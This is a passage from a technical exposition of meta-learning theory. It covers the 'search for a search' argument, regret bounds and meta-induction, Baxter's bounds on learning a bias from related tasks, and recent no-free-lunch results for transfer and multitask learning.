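For the search for a search, Dembski and Marks treat every probability distribution over the *K* candidates as a possible search and give all of them equal weight. The average search then does exactly as well as a blind guess. With a single target, the share of searches that reach it with probability *q* or more is

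$$(1-q)^{K-1}$$

The proof is geometric. The distributions over three candidates form a triangle, and those that give the target at least probability *q* form a smaller triangle with sides 1 − *q* times as long, so its area is (1 − *q*)² times as large. With *n* candidates, the exponent is *n* − 1. In the grid, only one search in 32,768 has at least an even chance of reaching the target, whereas one blind guess in sixteen hits it. When *p* and *q* are both small, the share of searches that reach the target with probability at least *q* is close to e^(−q/p). The negative logarithm of this share is about *q*/*p*, which grows exponentially with the active information. This is what Dembski and Marks mean when they say that the difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially.

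Advocates of intelligent design argue from this that evolution needs an outside source of information, because finding a good search requires another search, which must itself be found. According to *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), they identify this source with an intelligent designer. Dembski was still applying the principle to the origin of life in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), a January episode of the podcast ID The Future.

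The argument makes the same uniform assumption as the original theorems, one level higher. Dembski and Marks justify it with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which says that events should get equal probability when nothing is known about them. But not knowing which search is operating does not show that searches are drawn at random from all distributions. In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) make this objection to a later version of the argument by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. They point out that most of the searches in that average cannot involve moving towards fitter organisms, since some ignore fitness and others move towards less fit organisms.

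Felsenstein and English consider an organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases, which has 3,000 neighbouring sequences that differ in one base. The organism starts from a random sequence and in each generation moves to the fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter. After one step, it is about 3,001 times as likely to have reached the fittest sequence as a blind guess is. In simulations, English gave each sequence an unrelated random fitness, which is nearly the worst case for this method. The organism still typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. Real fitness varies more smoothly, because under the laws of physics, distant parts usually affect each other only weakly. Felsenstein and English leave the question of whether those laws need a designer to cosmologists.

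Dembski and Marks are right that adding levels of search gains nothing if every level is uniform. But their formula measures how hard it is to find a good search by drawing one at random. An outer loop instead learns from past tasks, and in the environment with five tasks it reaches 74% after only ten past tasks.

### Guarantees relative to the best available learner

Some methods of combining learners have a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of tasks, with no assumption about probabilities. Suppose *K* learners each predict the next label in a sequence before seeing it. The regret of a combined method is how many more errors it makes than the single learner that turns out to have made the fewest.

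Always following the learner with the best record so far does not guarantee low regret. Suppose one learner always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the true label is always the opposite of what the current leader predicts. Over 1,000 rounds, following the leader produces 1,000 errors, while the better of the two learners makes at most 500.

A safer method gives every learner a weight of 1 at the start. In each round, it picks a learner at random with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that learner's prediction. It then multiplies the weight of every learner that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. If *L** is the number of errors the best learner makes in *T* rounds, the expected number of errors *L* of the combined method satisfies

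$$L - L^{*} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The proof tracks the total weight of all learners. At the end, this total is at least the weight of the best learner, e^(−ηL*). In each round, the total shrinks by an amount that depends on the probability that the combined method errs, so after *T* rounds it is at most K·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms of these lower and upper limits gives the bound. With the best choice of η, the right side of the bound equals √(T ln K / 2).

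With 16 learners and 1,000 rounds, the combined method makes at most about 37 more errors than the best learner, or 3.7% of the rounds. With 100,000 rounds the difference is at most about 372 errors, or less than 0.4%. If one of the 16 learners has the bias that suits the five-task environment and errs on about 200 of 1,000 predictions, the combined method errs on at most about 237. If every learner in the pool errs half the time, the combined method can do so too without violating the guarantee.

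The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all sequences of 1,000 labels, each of the 16 learners makes 500 errors, and so does the combined method. The best learner in hindsight averages fewer than 500, because one of the 16 is usually lucky. If their predictions are unrelated, it makes about 472 errors on average, so the combined method's average regret is about 28, below the limit of 37.

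The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses such results to answer Hume. In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, he accepts that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but defends "meta-induction", which combines the predictions of all accessible methods according to their past success. In the long run, it does at least as well as any of those methods, whatever the world is like. He then argues that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so meta-induction gives a reason to rely on ordinary induction now.

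Wolpert accepts the regret bounds but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The bounds compare two methods' errors on the same sequence, which he calls a head-to-head comparison, whereas his theorem compares only each method's separate average error. He argues that, under standard Bayesian decision theory, head-to-head differences give no reason to prefer one method over the other. He also doubts that the bounds describe science well, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every observation.

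In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) replies that Wolpert's averages are not neutral. Giving every sequence equal weight means giving zero probability to the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, even though there are uncountably many such worlds and they are the only ones where intelligent prediction can succeed. Averaging over all distributions doesn't avoid the problem, because that average is itself uniform. Schurz admits that meta-induction has a small regret in the short run, but considers this acceptable for a method that does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in hostile ones.

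They also disagree about an alternative that gives equal weight to every frequency of 1s rather than to every sequence. Under this alternative, a sequence of 100 labels is as likely to contain ninety 1s as fifty, and past labels help predict later ones, as in the bottom row of the table. Wolpert objects that statistical physics relies on equal weights for patterns and that thousands of experiments support this. Schurz answers that he never advocated equal weights for frequencies, and that those who do are describing reasonable degrees of belief before any evidence, which experiments on physical systems do not test.

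Schurz also responds to the anti-cross-validation example. His theorem covers only methods whose predictions are accessible, and if meta-induction can observe the opposite method, it will match that method's success wherever the opposite method is best. Adding an opposite for each of the 16 learners would raise the limit on regret over 1,000 rounds only from about 37 errors to about 42. But no pool contains every rival. Belot proves that every method for predicting the next digit of an endless sequence has an "evil twin", a method that succeeds only on sequences where the first one fails. If meta-induction adds its own twin to its pool, the enlarged method has a new twin outside the pool.

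## Baxter's model: how much related tasks can save

The five-task environment is small enough to work out by hand. An outer loop reached 74% accuracy there after ten past tasks and could never exceed 80%. For environments in general, Baxter proved that a bias that suits past tasks will probably suit new ones too if the learner has seen enough tasks and enough examples of each, and he gave bounds on how many are enough. When the bias is a set of features, he also worked out how many examples per task the learner saves.

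### A family of hypothesis spaces

Baxter adds a family of hypothesis spaces, written ℍ, to the environment *Q* and the loss er_Q(H). The loss is the average error of the best answers in a hypothesis space *H*. Each space in ℍ is one bias the outer loop could adopt, and it searches for the space with the smallest loss.

Suppose the designer believes that the 512 images of the nine-cell grid fall into 64 groups whose members always have the same label, but does not know which images belong together. Each way of dividing the images into 64 groups defines one hypothesis space, which contains the 2⁶⁴ answers that give all members of a group the same label. The family contains all these spaces, more than 10⁸³⁵ of them, including the one that ignores shifts.

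Once the outer loop has found the right division, the learner can identify a new task from 64 well-chosen examples. Without that division, it has to consider every answer in every space of the family. Any labeling of the images respects some division into 64 groups, so the family as a whole contains all 2⁵¹² answers, and the learner needs all 512 labels to be sure of the task. Learning the bias therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of eight.

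Baxter requires every space in the family to be smaller than the set of all possible answers. Otherwise the outer loop could choose that set, since no space can have a smaller loss, and be no better prepared for the next task than before.

The outer loop cannot calculate er_Q(H), because it does not know *Q*. Instead it receives *n* tasks drawn from *Q*, with *m* examples of each. For each space, it finds the answer that best fits each training set and averages the errors of these answers:

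$$\hat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf z}(H)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\inf_{h\in H}\hat{\mathrm{er}}_{z_i}(h)$$

Here *z_i* is the training set for task *i*, and the error inside the sum is the share of the examples in *z_i* that *h* gets wrong.

This estimate can be too optimistic if *m* is small. With 20 examples of the letter A, a space with the wrong groups may well contain an answer that fits them all, even though none of its answers is right for the other images. The estimate can also be too optimistic if *n* is small, because a space may suit every task used in the outer loop but few others.

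### Measuring the size of a family

The more spaces an outer loop can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. There can be infinitely many spaces, as in a neural network, where each setting of the weights gives a different one, so Baxter counts nearly identical spaces as one.

The idea is like counting the phone masts a town needs so that every house is within one kilometre of a mast. A town can have any number of houses, but if they stand close together, a few masts are enough. In the model, the houses are hypothesis spaces, and the distance between two spaces is the difference between their best errors on a task, averaged over the tasks in the environment. The covering number is the smallest number of reference points such that every space lies within ε of one of them. The capacity of the family is the largest covering number over all environments.

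The model uses two capacities. The first, C(ε, ℍ\*), measures the variety of the spaces and determines how many tasks the outer loop needs. The second, C(ε, ℍⁿ), measures the variety of answers the learner can give to *n* tasks at once when all *n* answers must come from the same space, and it determines how many examples the learner needs of each task.

### How many tasks and examples are enough

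The main theorem has two conditions, one on *n* and one on *m*. Let ε be the error we are willing to tolerate and δ the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. Suppose that

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C(\varepsilon/32,\mathbb H^*)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

and

$$m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C(\varepsilon/32,\mathbb H^{n})}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

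Then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every space *H* in the family satisfies

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H)\le \hat{\mathrm{er}}_{\mathbf z}(H)+\varepsilon$$

Because this holds for every space at once, it doesn't depend on how the outer loop searches the family. If the loop finds a space that fits the past tasks well, that space probably contains good answers to new tasks from the same environment.

The logarithms come from adding up small probabilities. Suppose the learner knew the best error that one particular space allows on each of the *n* tasks. These errors are independent draws from the same distribution, so the chance that their average differs from the space's true loss by more than ε shrinks exponentially as *nε*² grows. With many spaces, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances. Neighbouring spaces have nearly the same errors,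 so the sum only has to include the reference points. Keeping the total below δ then takes a number of tasks proportional to ln(C/δ)/ε². The same argument, applied to all *n* × *m* examples together, gives the condition on *m*.

Suppose we want an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, so ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With the smallest possible capacity, 1, the condition on *n* is 25,600 × ln 160, or about 130,000 tasks. The condition on *m* is at least 6,400 examples of each task, for a total of more than 800 million examples. A family with a capacity of 1 may contain only one space, in which case there is nothing to choose in the outer loop.

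Much of this comes from the method of proof. If the learner knew the exact best error on each task it had seen, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, would give the same confidence about a single space after 150 tasks. For the 64 groups, the logarithm of the number of divisions is about 1,924, so the theorem's condition is met at about 49 million tasks. But suppose that each task labels every group "yes" or "no" by a fair coin toss, and that the outer loop sees all 512 labels of each past task. Images from the same group then always have the same label, while two images from different groups have a one in 65,536 chance of matching in all of 16 tasks. Since there are 2,016 pairs of groups, the outer loop can identify the correct division after 16 tasks with a probability of about 97%.

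Such a gap does not contradict the theorem, which covers every possible environment, including much less helpful ones. However, the bound should not be used to predict how many tasks a real system needs. Baxter could not prove that large numbers of tasks are necessary, and his experiment with Japanese characters suggests that they are not. In the theory, the number of tasks sufficient for learning grows in proportion to the number of adjustable weights in the features. The features in his experiment had several hundred thousand weights, yet 400 characters were enough. He suggests that the proof may be loose because it does not take into account how simple the task-specific part is.

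The theorem proves that learning to learn is possible, because for any family with finite capacities, some finite number of tasks and examples is enough, whatever the environment. These numbers grow slowly with capacity. Multiplying the capacity by 1,000 raises the sufficient number of tasks, *n*, in the example above from about 130,000 to about 307,000. If the chosen space always fits the past tasks without error, the sufficient numbers of tasks and examples grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

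### A good average and bad tasks

Since er_Q is an average over tasks, a space with a small loss can still fail badly on some of them. Baxter limits how often this happens with Markov's inequality, a general fact about averages of numbers that are never negative. For any error level γ,

$$\Pr\left\{P:\ \inf_{h\in H}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\ge\gamma\right\}\le\frac{\mathrm{er}_Q(H)}{\gamma}$$

If the loss is 0.01, for example, at most 2% of tasks can have a best error of 0.5 or more.

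Those 2% may really exist. Suppose 98% of tasks involve recognising a letter, and the other 2% involve telling commas from apostrophes, which occur equally often. A space that ignores vertical shifts may contain a perfect answer to every letter task, but it must give commas and apostrophes the same label, so its best error on the punctuation tasks is one half. Its average loss over all tasks is then exactly 0.01. An outer loop that has seen 50 tasks has a 36% chance of having met no punctuation tasks, in which case its data contain no evidence against the space.

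The guarantee therefore provides little information about performance on rare tasks, even when they come from the same environment as the others. A small average loss is not much reassurance if a failure on one of them would be very serious.

### Shared features and the k + W/n rule

In character recognition, engineers traditionally choose a small set of features, and the system then learns each character as a simple function of them. Baxter treats the choice of features as a bias that the learner can learn. In his model, a neural network with *W* adjustable weights turns an image into *k* numbers, the features. The answer to each task is a weighted sum of the features, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. All tasks share the *W* network weights, but each task has its own weights in the sum, roughly *k* of them. Each setting of the *W* weights gives one hypothesis space, so learning good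 features means finding a good space in the family.

To see how many examples this takes, count the reference points. Suppose that *r* values are enough to approximate one weight to the required precision. The shared part then needs about *r*^W reference points, and the task-specific weights of *n* tasks need about *r*^(nk). Since any choice of features can go with any choice of sums, the whole set of answers needs about *r*^(W+nk). Its logarithm is (*W* + *nk*) ln *r*. The condition on *m* divides this logarithm by *n*, because each of the *n* tasks contributes examples to the same total. The number of examples per task is therefore proportional to

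$$k+\frac{W}{n}$$

The constants, the factor 1/ε² and some logarithms are left out here. With these dropped, a learner that studies one task by itself needs *k* + *W* examples, and one that already knows the right features needs *k*. Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, a short paper he wrote in the 1990s, calls the ratio between the need for one task alone and the need per task for *n* tasks the "n-task gain". For shared features it is approximately

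$$G(n)=\frac{k+W}{k+W/n}$$

The table shows this for two networks, one whose shared part is a hundred times as large as its task-specific part and one whose two parts are the same size.

| Number of tasks | Examples per task, k = 10 and W = 1,000 | Gain | Examples per task, k = 500 and W = 500 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 9.2 | 550 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 50.5 | 505 | 1.98 |
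| 1,000 | 11 | 91.8 | 500.5 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 101 | 500 | 2 |

In the first network, learning ten tasks together takes about a ninth as many examples per task as learning one alone. But the learner needs at least ten examples of each task however many it studies, so the gain never exceeds 101. In the second network, the gain never exceeds 2, and ten tasks give most of that. In general, the gain cannot exceed 1 + *W*/*k*, and the learner reaches about half that limit with *W*/*k* tasks.

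The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law in computer engineering, with examples in place of time and tasks in place of processors. Under Amdahl's law, a job can never take less time than the part that cannot be sped up. If that part takes a tenth of the original time, the whole job can become at most ten times as fast. Here the examples needed to learn the features are divided among the tasks, but each task still needs its own examples for the task-specific part. In the first network, that part accounts for 10 of the 1,010 examples, so the number of examples per task can fall by at most a factor of 1,010/10 = 101.

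The examples in the table are enough for the *n* tasks that the learner studies together. For the features to work on new tasks as well, the theorem also requires the number of tasks to grow in proportion to *W*. In the first network, 100 tasks with 20 examples each would meet the condition for doing well on those tasks but not the condition for learning to learn. As with the Japanese characters, far fewer tasks may be enough in practice.

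Baxter tested the rule on a small artificial environment. The inputs were the 385 strings of ten binary digits with between one and four 1s. The correct label depended only on the number of 1s, so there were 14 different tasks, excluding the two that give every input the same label. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 21, the network needed fewer examples of each to do well. With a single task and 131 examples, it learned that task perfectly, but its features did not separate inputs with two, three and four 1s, because the task did not require it. With 13 tasks and 31 examples of each, the features separated all four kinds of input cleanly.

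This agrees with the theory, although the environment was easy. The tasks shared a simple structure that the network could represent, and because they were drawn with replacement, 13 draws would be expected to include only about nine of the 14 tasks. A learner that knew that only the number of 1s mattered would need just four well-chosen examples per task.

### Is the rule more than an upper bound?

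The argument so far shows that about *k* + *W*/*n* examples are enough, but this alone doesn't prove that learning several tasks together saves anything. If a single task needed far fewer than *k* + *W* examples, the gain would be smaller than the formula suggests.

For networks whose features and answers take only two values, Baxter proved a lower bound of the same form. It uses a version of the VC dimension for several tasks. Arrange *m* inputs for each of *n* tasks in a table with *n* rows. The dimension is the largest *m* for which some table exists that the family can label in every possible way, using answers from a single space for all the rows. If a learner has too few examples relative to this dimension, then whatever its method, there is a set of *n* tasks on which it has at least a small fixed chance of doing noticeably worse than the best answers in the family. For these networks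 the dimension is at least

$$\frac12\left(\left\lfloor\frac{W}{2n}\right\rfloor+k+1\right)$$

and at most 2(*W*/*n* + *k* + 1) times a logarithm that depends on the size of the network. The lower and upper bounds both fall with *n* in the same way, and neither falls below a level set by *k*. This means that both the saving and its limit are real for these networks.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. A network with 88 inputs, ten hidden units and ten features has 1,000 shared weights. For ten tasks, the dimension is between 31 and about 1,500 according to the bounds, and 110 according to the simple formula. The gain ceiling of 101 is therefore a good guide to how the saving depends on *W* and *k*, but not a precise prediction for a particular network.

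### The information needed per task

Lower bounds are harder to prove when outputs can be any real number, because a single real number can carry an unlimited amount of information. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2019), also written in the 1990s, avoids this problem by measuring information instead of counting examples.

In this version, the environment serves as the Bayesian prior. It is the actual source of the tasks, not just a belief, so a learner can learn about it by collecting tasks. The learner starts with a set of candidate priors that includes the true one, assigns each a probability, and updates these probabilities as tasks arrive.

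Baxter uses face recognition to illustrate the value of the true prior. If a learner knew which classifiers are plausible for faces, a single photograph of a person would almost rule out all other individuals. A few more photographs of that person, smiling, frowning, bearded and clean-shaven, would rule out classifiers for "smiling people" or "bearded people". A learner without this knowledge would typically need thousands of examples.

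Let *a′* be the average information that a learner needs to identify a task if it already knows the environment. For a learner that doesn't know the environment and learns *n* tasks together, the information needed per task approaches

$$a'+b'\,\frac{\log n}{n}$$

where *b′* is half the number of unknown quantities that distinguish one candidate environment from another. The term *a′* is the cost of the task itself. The other term is each task's share of the cost of not knowing the environment. Roughly, *n* tasks determine each unknown quantity to a precision of about 1/√n, and specifying a number that precisely takes about ½ log₂ *n* bits. The total cost of ignorance is therefore about *b′* log₂ *n* bits. Since this grows much more slowly than the number of tasks, the cost per task tends to zero.

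Suppose each task has ten weights of its own, stored with 8 bits each, and there are 1,000 shared weights. Then *a′* is 80 bits and *b′* is 500. The formula gives about 85 bits per task for 1,000 tasks and 80.7 bits for 10,000, and it never gives less than 80. It is reliable only for large *n*. For a single task, log *n* is zero, so the formula adds no bits for the learner's ignorance of its environment, although that ignorance is greatest then. For any given number of tasks, the formula may also fail for some of the candidate environments, but their combined probability tends to zero as *n* grows.

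This calculation assumes that the learner is told about each task directly. In practice it only sees examples. For that case Baxter considers a learner that has seen *m* examples of each of *n* tasks and measures how much extra information it needs to encode the next one. If each task has *a* unknowns of its own and all tasks share *b*, this loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2m}\left(a+\frac{b}{n}\right)$$

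It is (*a* + *b*)/2*m* with separate learning and *a*/2*m* with full knowledge of the environment. The rule *k* + *W*/*n* holds again, with *a* in place of *k* and *b* in place of *W*, but here it is an equality for large *m* rather than an upper bound. In this model, a learner that already knows the environment does better than one that learns each task separately by a factor of 1 + *b*/*a*, and no number of past tasks can give a larger improvement.

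### What a learned bias cannot solve

All these results compare the learner with the best it could do inside the family ℍ. The main theorem guarantees that a space's loss is close to its error on past tasks, but not that either is small. If the images in the nine-cell grid fell into 200 groups that needed separate labels, no division into 64 groups would suit the environment, and more past tasks would only make this clearer. The family is chosen before any data arrive, and Baxter calls this choice the hyper-bias.

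If the hyper-bias is a family containing only the smallest space with good answers to all the tasks, new tasks need as few examples as possible, but the outer loop has nothing to learn because the designer has already chosen the space. If the family contains only the set of all possible answers, the outer loop also has nothing to learn, because it has no narrower space to choose. Learning to learn is useful between these extremes, when the designer knows that some restriction would work but not which one.

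The choice of family therefore remains a guess. In his overview of both models, Baxter says that learning a bias can in a sense never solve this part of Hume's problem, although the guess can be weaker than before.

One could also try to learn the family ℍ. Baxter lists this as an open question and mentions work by John Langford that extends the model from two levels to any number. But someone would still have to choose the outer loop's set of candidate families in advance. Whether tasks count as related also depends on the family. Baxter notes that if ℍ contains every hypothesis space, then every collection of tasks is related, because some space suits them all.

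### What a limit would rest on

The most important assumption behind the gain ceiling is that all tasks, past and future, come independently from one fixed environment *Q*. Baxter writes that this assumption makes the guarantees provable. It fails if the tasks change over time, if earlier tasks influence which ones come next, or if the learner chooses its own tasks. The guarantee for new tasks then no longer applies, and the learner may save less than the formula gives, or nothing at all. The ceiling is no longer guaranteed either, since the model doesn't cover, for example, a learner that can choose tasks that are easier to learn from.

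Even with a fixed environment, it may be unclear which tasks belong to it. Baxter sees little doubt about this for faces or speech but more for medical problems. He also notes evidence that treating too many tasks as related can make learning worse, which later theory examines in detail.

The ceiling also depends on a fixed family of hypothesis spaces, because *W* and *k* describe how that family divides what there is to learn into shared and task-specific parts. Suppose a network has 500 task-specific weights, but in the actual environment the right values of all 500 always follow from ten numbers. A better family would make the rule that gives the weights from those numbers part of the shared features. Once a learner using that family had learned the rule, it would need about ten examples per task instead of 500. A ceiling of 2 for the first family therefore doesn't limit what a learner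 with a different family could achieve in the same environment. A limit that holds for every family would have to come from how much the environment's tasks differ once everything they share is known.

Finally, Baxter's theorems bound the number of examples needed but not the computing time a search takes, and he describes the effect of related tasks on computing time as a separate line of research. For neural-network features, he shows how gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, can search for a good space, although it may stop at one that is only better than its neighbours. With the same examples, computing time can depend heavily on the search method. In the family of 64 groups, sixteen fully labelled tasks are enough to identify the division in the coin-toss environment, and comparing the labels finds it almost immediately. An outer loop that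 tested the 10⁸³⁵ divisions one by one would use the same examples but would never finish in practice.

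## When data from related tasks does not help

Baxter's formula gives the reduction in training data for a learner whose past tasks are enough to find the features it needs. The reduction can be much smaller even when the tasks share a lot of structure. The past tasks may not involve all the shared features, the learner may be unable to tell which past tasks are relevant, or the new tasks may come from a different environment.

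### Past tasks that leave out a feature

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 measurements from every blood sample, and each task is to predict the severity of one disease from them. Severity depends on only three features, say liver, kidney and thyroid function, and each feature is a weighted sum of the 100 measurements. The tasks share the 300 weights that define these features, and each task has three weights of its own, one for the effect of each feature on that disease.

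Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, bound the error on a new task in models of this kind. Let *d* be the number of measurements and *k* the number of features. The learner has *m* examples of each of *n* past tasks and *m′* examples of the new one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with random noise of variance 1 in the outcomes, its average squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction by at most

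$$\frac{kd}{c\,m\,n}+\frac{k}{m'}$$

The first term is the error from not knowing the shared features exactly, and the second is the error from learning the new task's own weights. *c* measures how well the inputs of the past tasks cover those of the new one, and equals 1 if all tasks have the same kind of input. With 1,000 examples of each of 100 past diseases, the first term is 0.003. With 30 examples of a new disease, the second is 0.1. A learner trained only on the new disease would have an error of about *d*/*m′*, so it would need about 970 examples to match the combined error of 0.103.

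The bound holds only if the past tasks are diverse enough. Write the three weights of past task *t* as a vector *w_t* with a length of about 1. For every direction *u* of length 1 in the space of features, Du and colleagues require

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(u\cdot w_t)^2\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\frac{n}{k}$$

The sum measures how much the past tasks use the feature, or mixture of features, that *u* represents. Its average over the *k* features is about *n*/*k*, so the condition means that no direction gets much less than an equal share.

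Now suppose that 50 of the 100 past diseases depend only on the liver and 50 only on the kidneys. The sums for the three features are 50, 50 and 0, so the condition fails. With enough data the learner finds the liver and kidney features almost perfectly, but it learns nothing about the thyroid. If its third feature is an arbitrary combination of the remaining measurements, that feature will on average explain only about 1% of the variation in a thyroid disease, so the learner has to learn that disease almost from scratch. More examples of the old diseases, or more liver and kidney diseases, would not help. The learner also cannot detect the gap, because its past data would look the same if no disease depended on the thyroid.

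Past data helps less when few of the past tasks use the feature that a new task needs. If only one of the 100 past diseases is a thyroid disease, the learner must estimate the thyroid feature's 100 weights from that disease's 1,000 examples. The resulting error for a new thyroid disease is about 100/1,000 = 0.1 instead of 0.003, which is as large as the error from learning the new task's own weights from 30 examples.

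Du and colleagues use this condition in place of Baxter's assumption that all tasks come independently from one environment. Andreas Maurer and colleagues showed in 2016 that under Baxter's assumption alone, the guaranteed error falls only as 1/√*n*, however many examples of each task the learner has, and that in some environments no faster rate is possible. With diverse tasks, all *m* × *n* past examples count towards learning the features.

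Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend this approach to features and task-specific parts of almost any form. They measure diversity by a number *ν*, the extent to which the past tasks cover the space of features. If *W* and *k* stand for the complexity of the shared and task-specific parts, their bound on the error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{k+W/n}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{k}{m'}}$$

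Baxter's *k* + *W*/*n* appears under the first root, and the diversity *ν* determines how much of what the learner gains from past tasks carries over to the new one. If *ν* falls from 1 to 0.1, the first term becomes ten times as large, and the learner needs 100 times as many past examples to make up for it. The bound also assumes that all tasks have the same input distribution and that the learner can represent the true features.

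A similar limit applies to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, when they learn a task from examples in their prompt. According to *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), a transformer trained on a few tasks with unlimited data may do perfectly on those tasks and still gain little on a new one. In the paper's experiments, transfer worked with fairly few training tasks, and worked better when the new task was closer to them.

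The shared features may also account for only part of each task. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, study tasks whose weights on the *d* measurements vary mostly within the *k* shared directions but also a little in every other direction. If the variance is 1 in each shared direction and *φ* in each of the others, the shared directions account for this share of the total:

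$$\frac{k}{k+\varphi(d-k)}$$

In the blood example, *φ* = 0.01 gives 76% and *φ* = 0.1 gives 24%, because 97 small variations add up. Datta and colleagues prove, and confirm in simulations, that the learner's estimate of the shared directions depends on this share as well as on the numbers of tasks and examples. They call *φ* "task diversity", so more diversity in their sense makes learning harder, whereas Du and colleagues use the term for coverage of the shared features, and more of that makes learning easier.

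### Not knowing which tasks are relevant

Even if some past tasks contain everything the learner needs, the learner may not know which ones they are. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows how serious this problem can be in a setting that looks favourable, where every task is a yes-or-no task and the same classifier in the hypothesis space is best for all of them.

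Tasks with the same best classifier can still differ in how much they reveal about it. Suppose a learner must find the blood reading above which a disease is present. In the hospital where it will be used, readings are spread evenly from this threshold to one unit above it. In a second hospital, readings cover the same range, but the number of patients rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If the learner sets the threshold 0.1 units too high, it misclassifies 10% of patients in the first hospital but only 1% in the second. A learner trained in the second hospital can therefore do well there while its threshold is still quite inaccurate.

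Hanneke and Kpotufe describe this relation with the transfer exponent. Let the excess error of a rule *h* on a task be its error minus that of the best classifier. A source task *P* has transfer exponent *ρ* with respect to a target task *D* if, for some constant *C* and every rule *h* the learner could choose,

$$\text{excess error on } D\;\le\; C\cdot(\text{excess error on } P)^{1/\rho}$$

When the two tasks share a best classifier, *m* source examples help about as much as *m*^(1/ρ) target examples. The table shows the equivalent number of target examples for 10,000 source examples, leaving out constants.

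| Transfer exponent | Worth in target examples | Largest excess error on the target if it is 0.01% on the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | 10% |

The second hospital has an exponent of 2 with respect to the first, because 10% is the square root of 1%. In the other direction, the exponent is 1 or less, since any error in the threshold affects fewer patients in the second hospital. A symmetric measure of distance between tasks cannot capture this difference. An exponent below 1 means that source examples are more useful than target examples. With an exponent of ½, for instance, 100 source examples are as useful as 10,000 target examples.

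Label noise also matters. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe it with a number *β* between 0 and 1. With *m* examples of a single task, the best achievable excess error is about *m*^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/*m* at *β* = 1 and 1/√*m* at *β* = 0. At *β* = 1, pooling the data from all tasks gives nearly the best possible result. The difficulty arises when *β* is below 1, where some labels can be almost random.

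Hanneke and Kpotufe prove their theorem using only two inputs. Every rule the learner considers gives the first input the same label, so the learner only has to find out whether the correct label of the second is yes or no. In a benign source task, every example shows the second input with its correct label. In a noisy source task, the second input is rare, and its label is correct only slightly more than half the time. The learner doesn't know which tasks are benign.

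Suppose each task has two examples, and 100 benign tasks all show the second input twice with its correct label. Suppose also that there are enough noisy tasks for a million of them to show the second input twice with the same label. About half of these million show "yes" and half "no", and chance typically makes one count exceed the other by about 1,000. The benign tasks look exactly like these noisy ones, and 100 tasks are too few to detect against a difference of that size. The noisy tasks lean towards the correct label, but too slightly to detect either. A learner that could identify one benign task would need only one of its examples to learn the correct label.

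The theorem covers every *β* below 1, provided that each source task has fewer than 2/*β* − 1 examples, which allows up to six when *β* = ¼. If there are enough source tasks, every learner has a case in which its excess error is at least a constant times *m′*^(−1/(2−β)), about what it could achieve with its *m′* target examples alone. Without target examples, the error stays above a fixed level however many source tasks there are. A learner given the ranking of tasks by relevance can make its error arbitrarily small with enough tasks.

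Baxter's guarantee concerns the average over tasks, while Hanneke and Kpotufe ask how well the learner does on one particular task, so the two results do not contradict each other. A better bias would not help Hanneke and Kpotufe's learner, because it already has a suitable hypothesis space.

More examples per task can sometimes solve the problem, because they let the learner compare the tasks. Suppose one source task has 100 examples whose labels are correct 75% of the time, and 10,000 other tasks have 100 examples each with coin-toss labels. Pooling all the examples is almost useless, because the good task contributes a surplus of about 50 correct labels, while the million coin tosses typically produce a chance surplus of about 1,000. But a learner that looks at each task separately can pick out the good one, because the chance that any of the coin-toss tasks has 75 or more identical labels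 is below 1%.

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that comparing tasks does not always work, however many examples each has. In their construction, even the useful source tasks, which they call fair, are noisy. The target task has the same distribution as the fair ones, and the learner has no target examples. The proof requires the number of tasks *n* to grow very quickly with the number of examples per task *m*:

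$$n\;\ge\; m^{\,m\beta/(1-\beta)}$$

At *β* = ½ this is *m*^*m*, or 3,125 tasks for five examples each and ten billion for ten.

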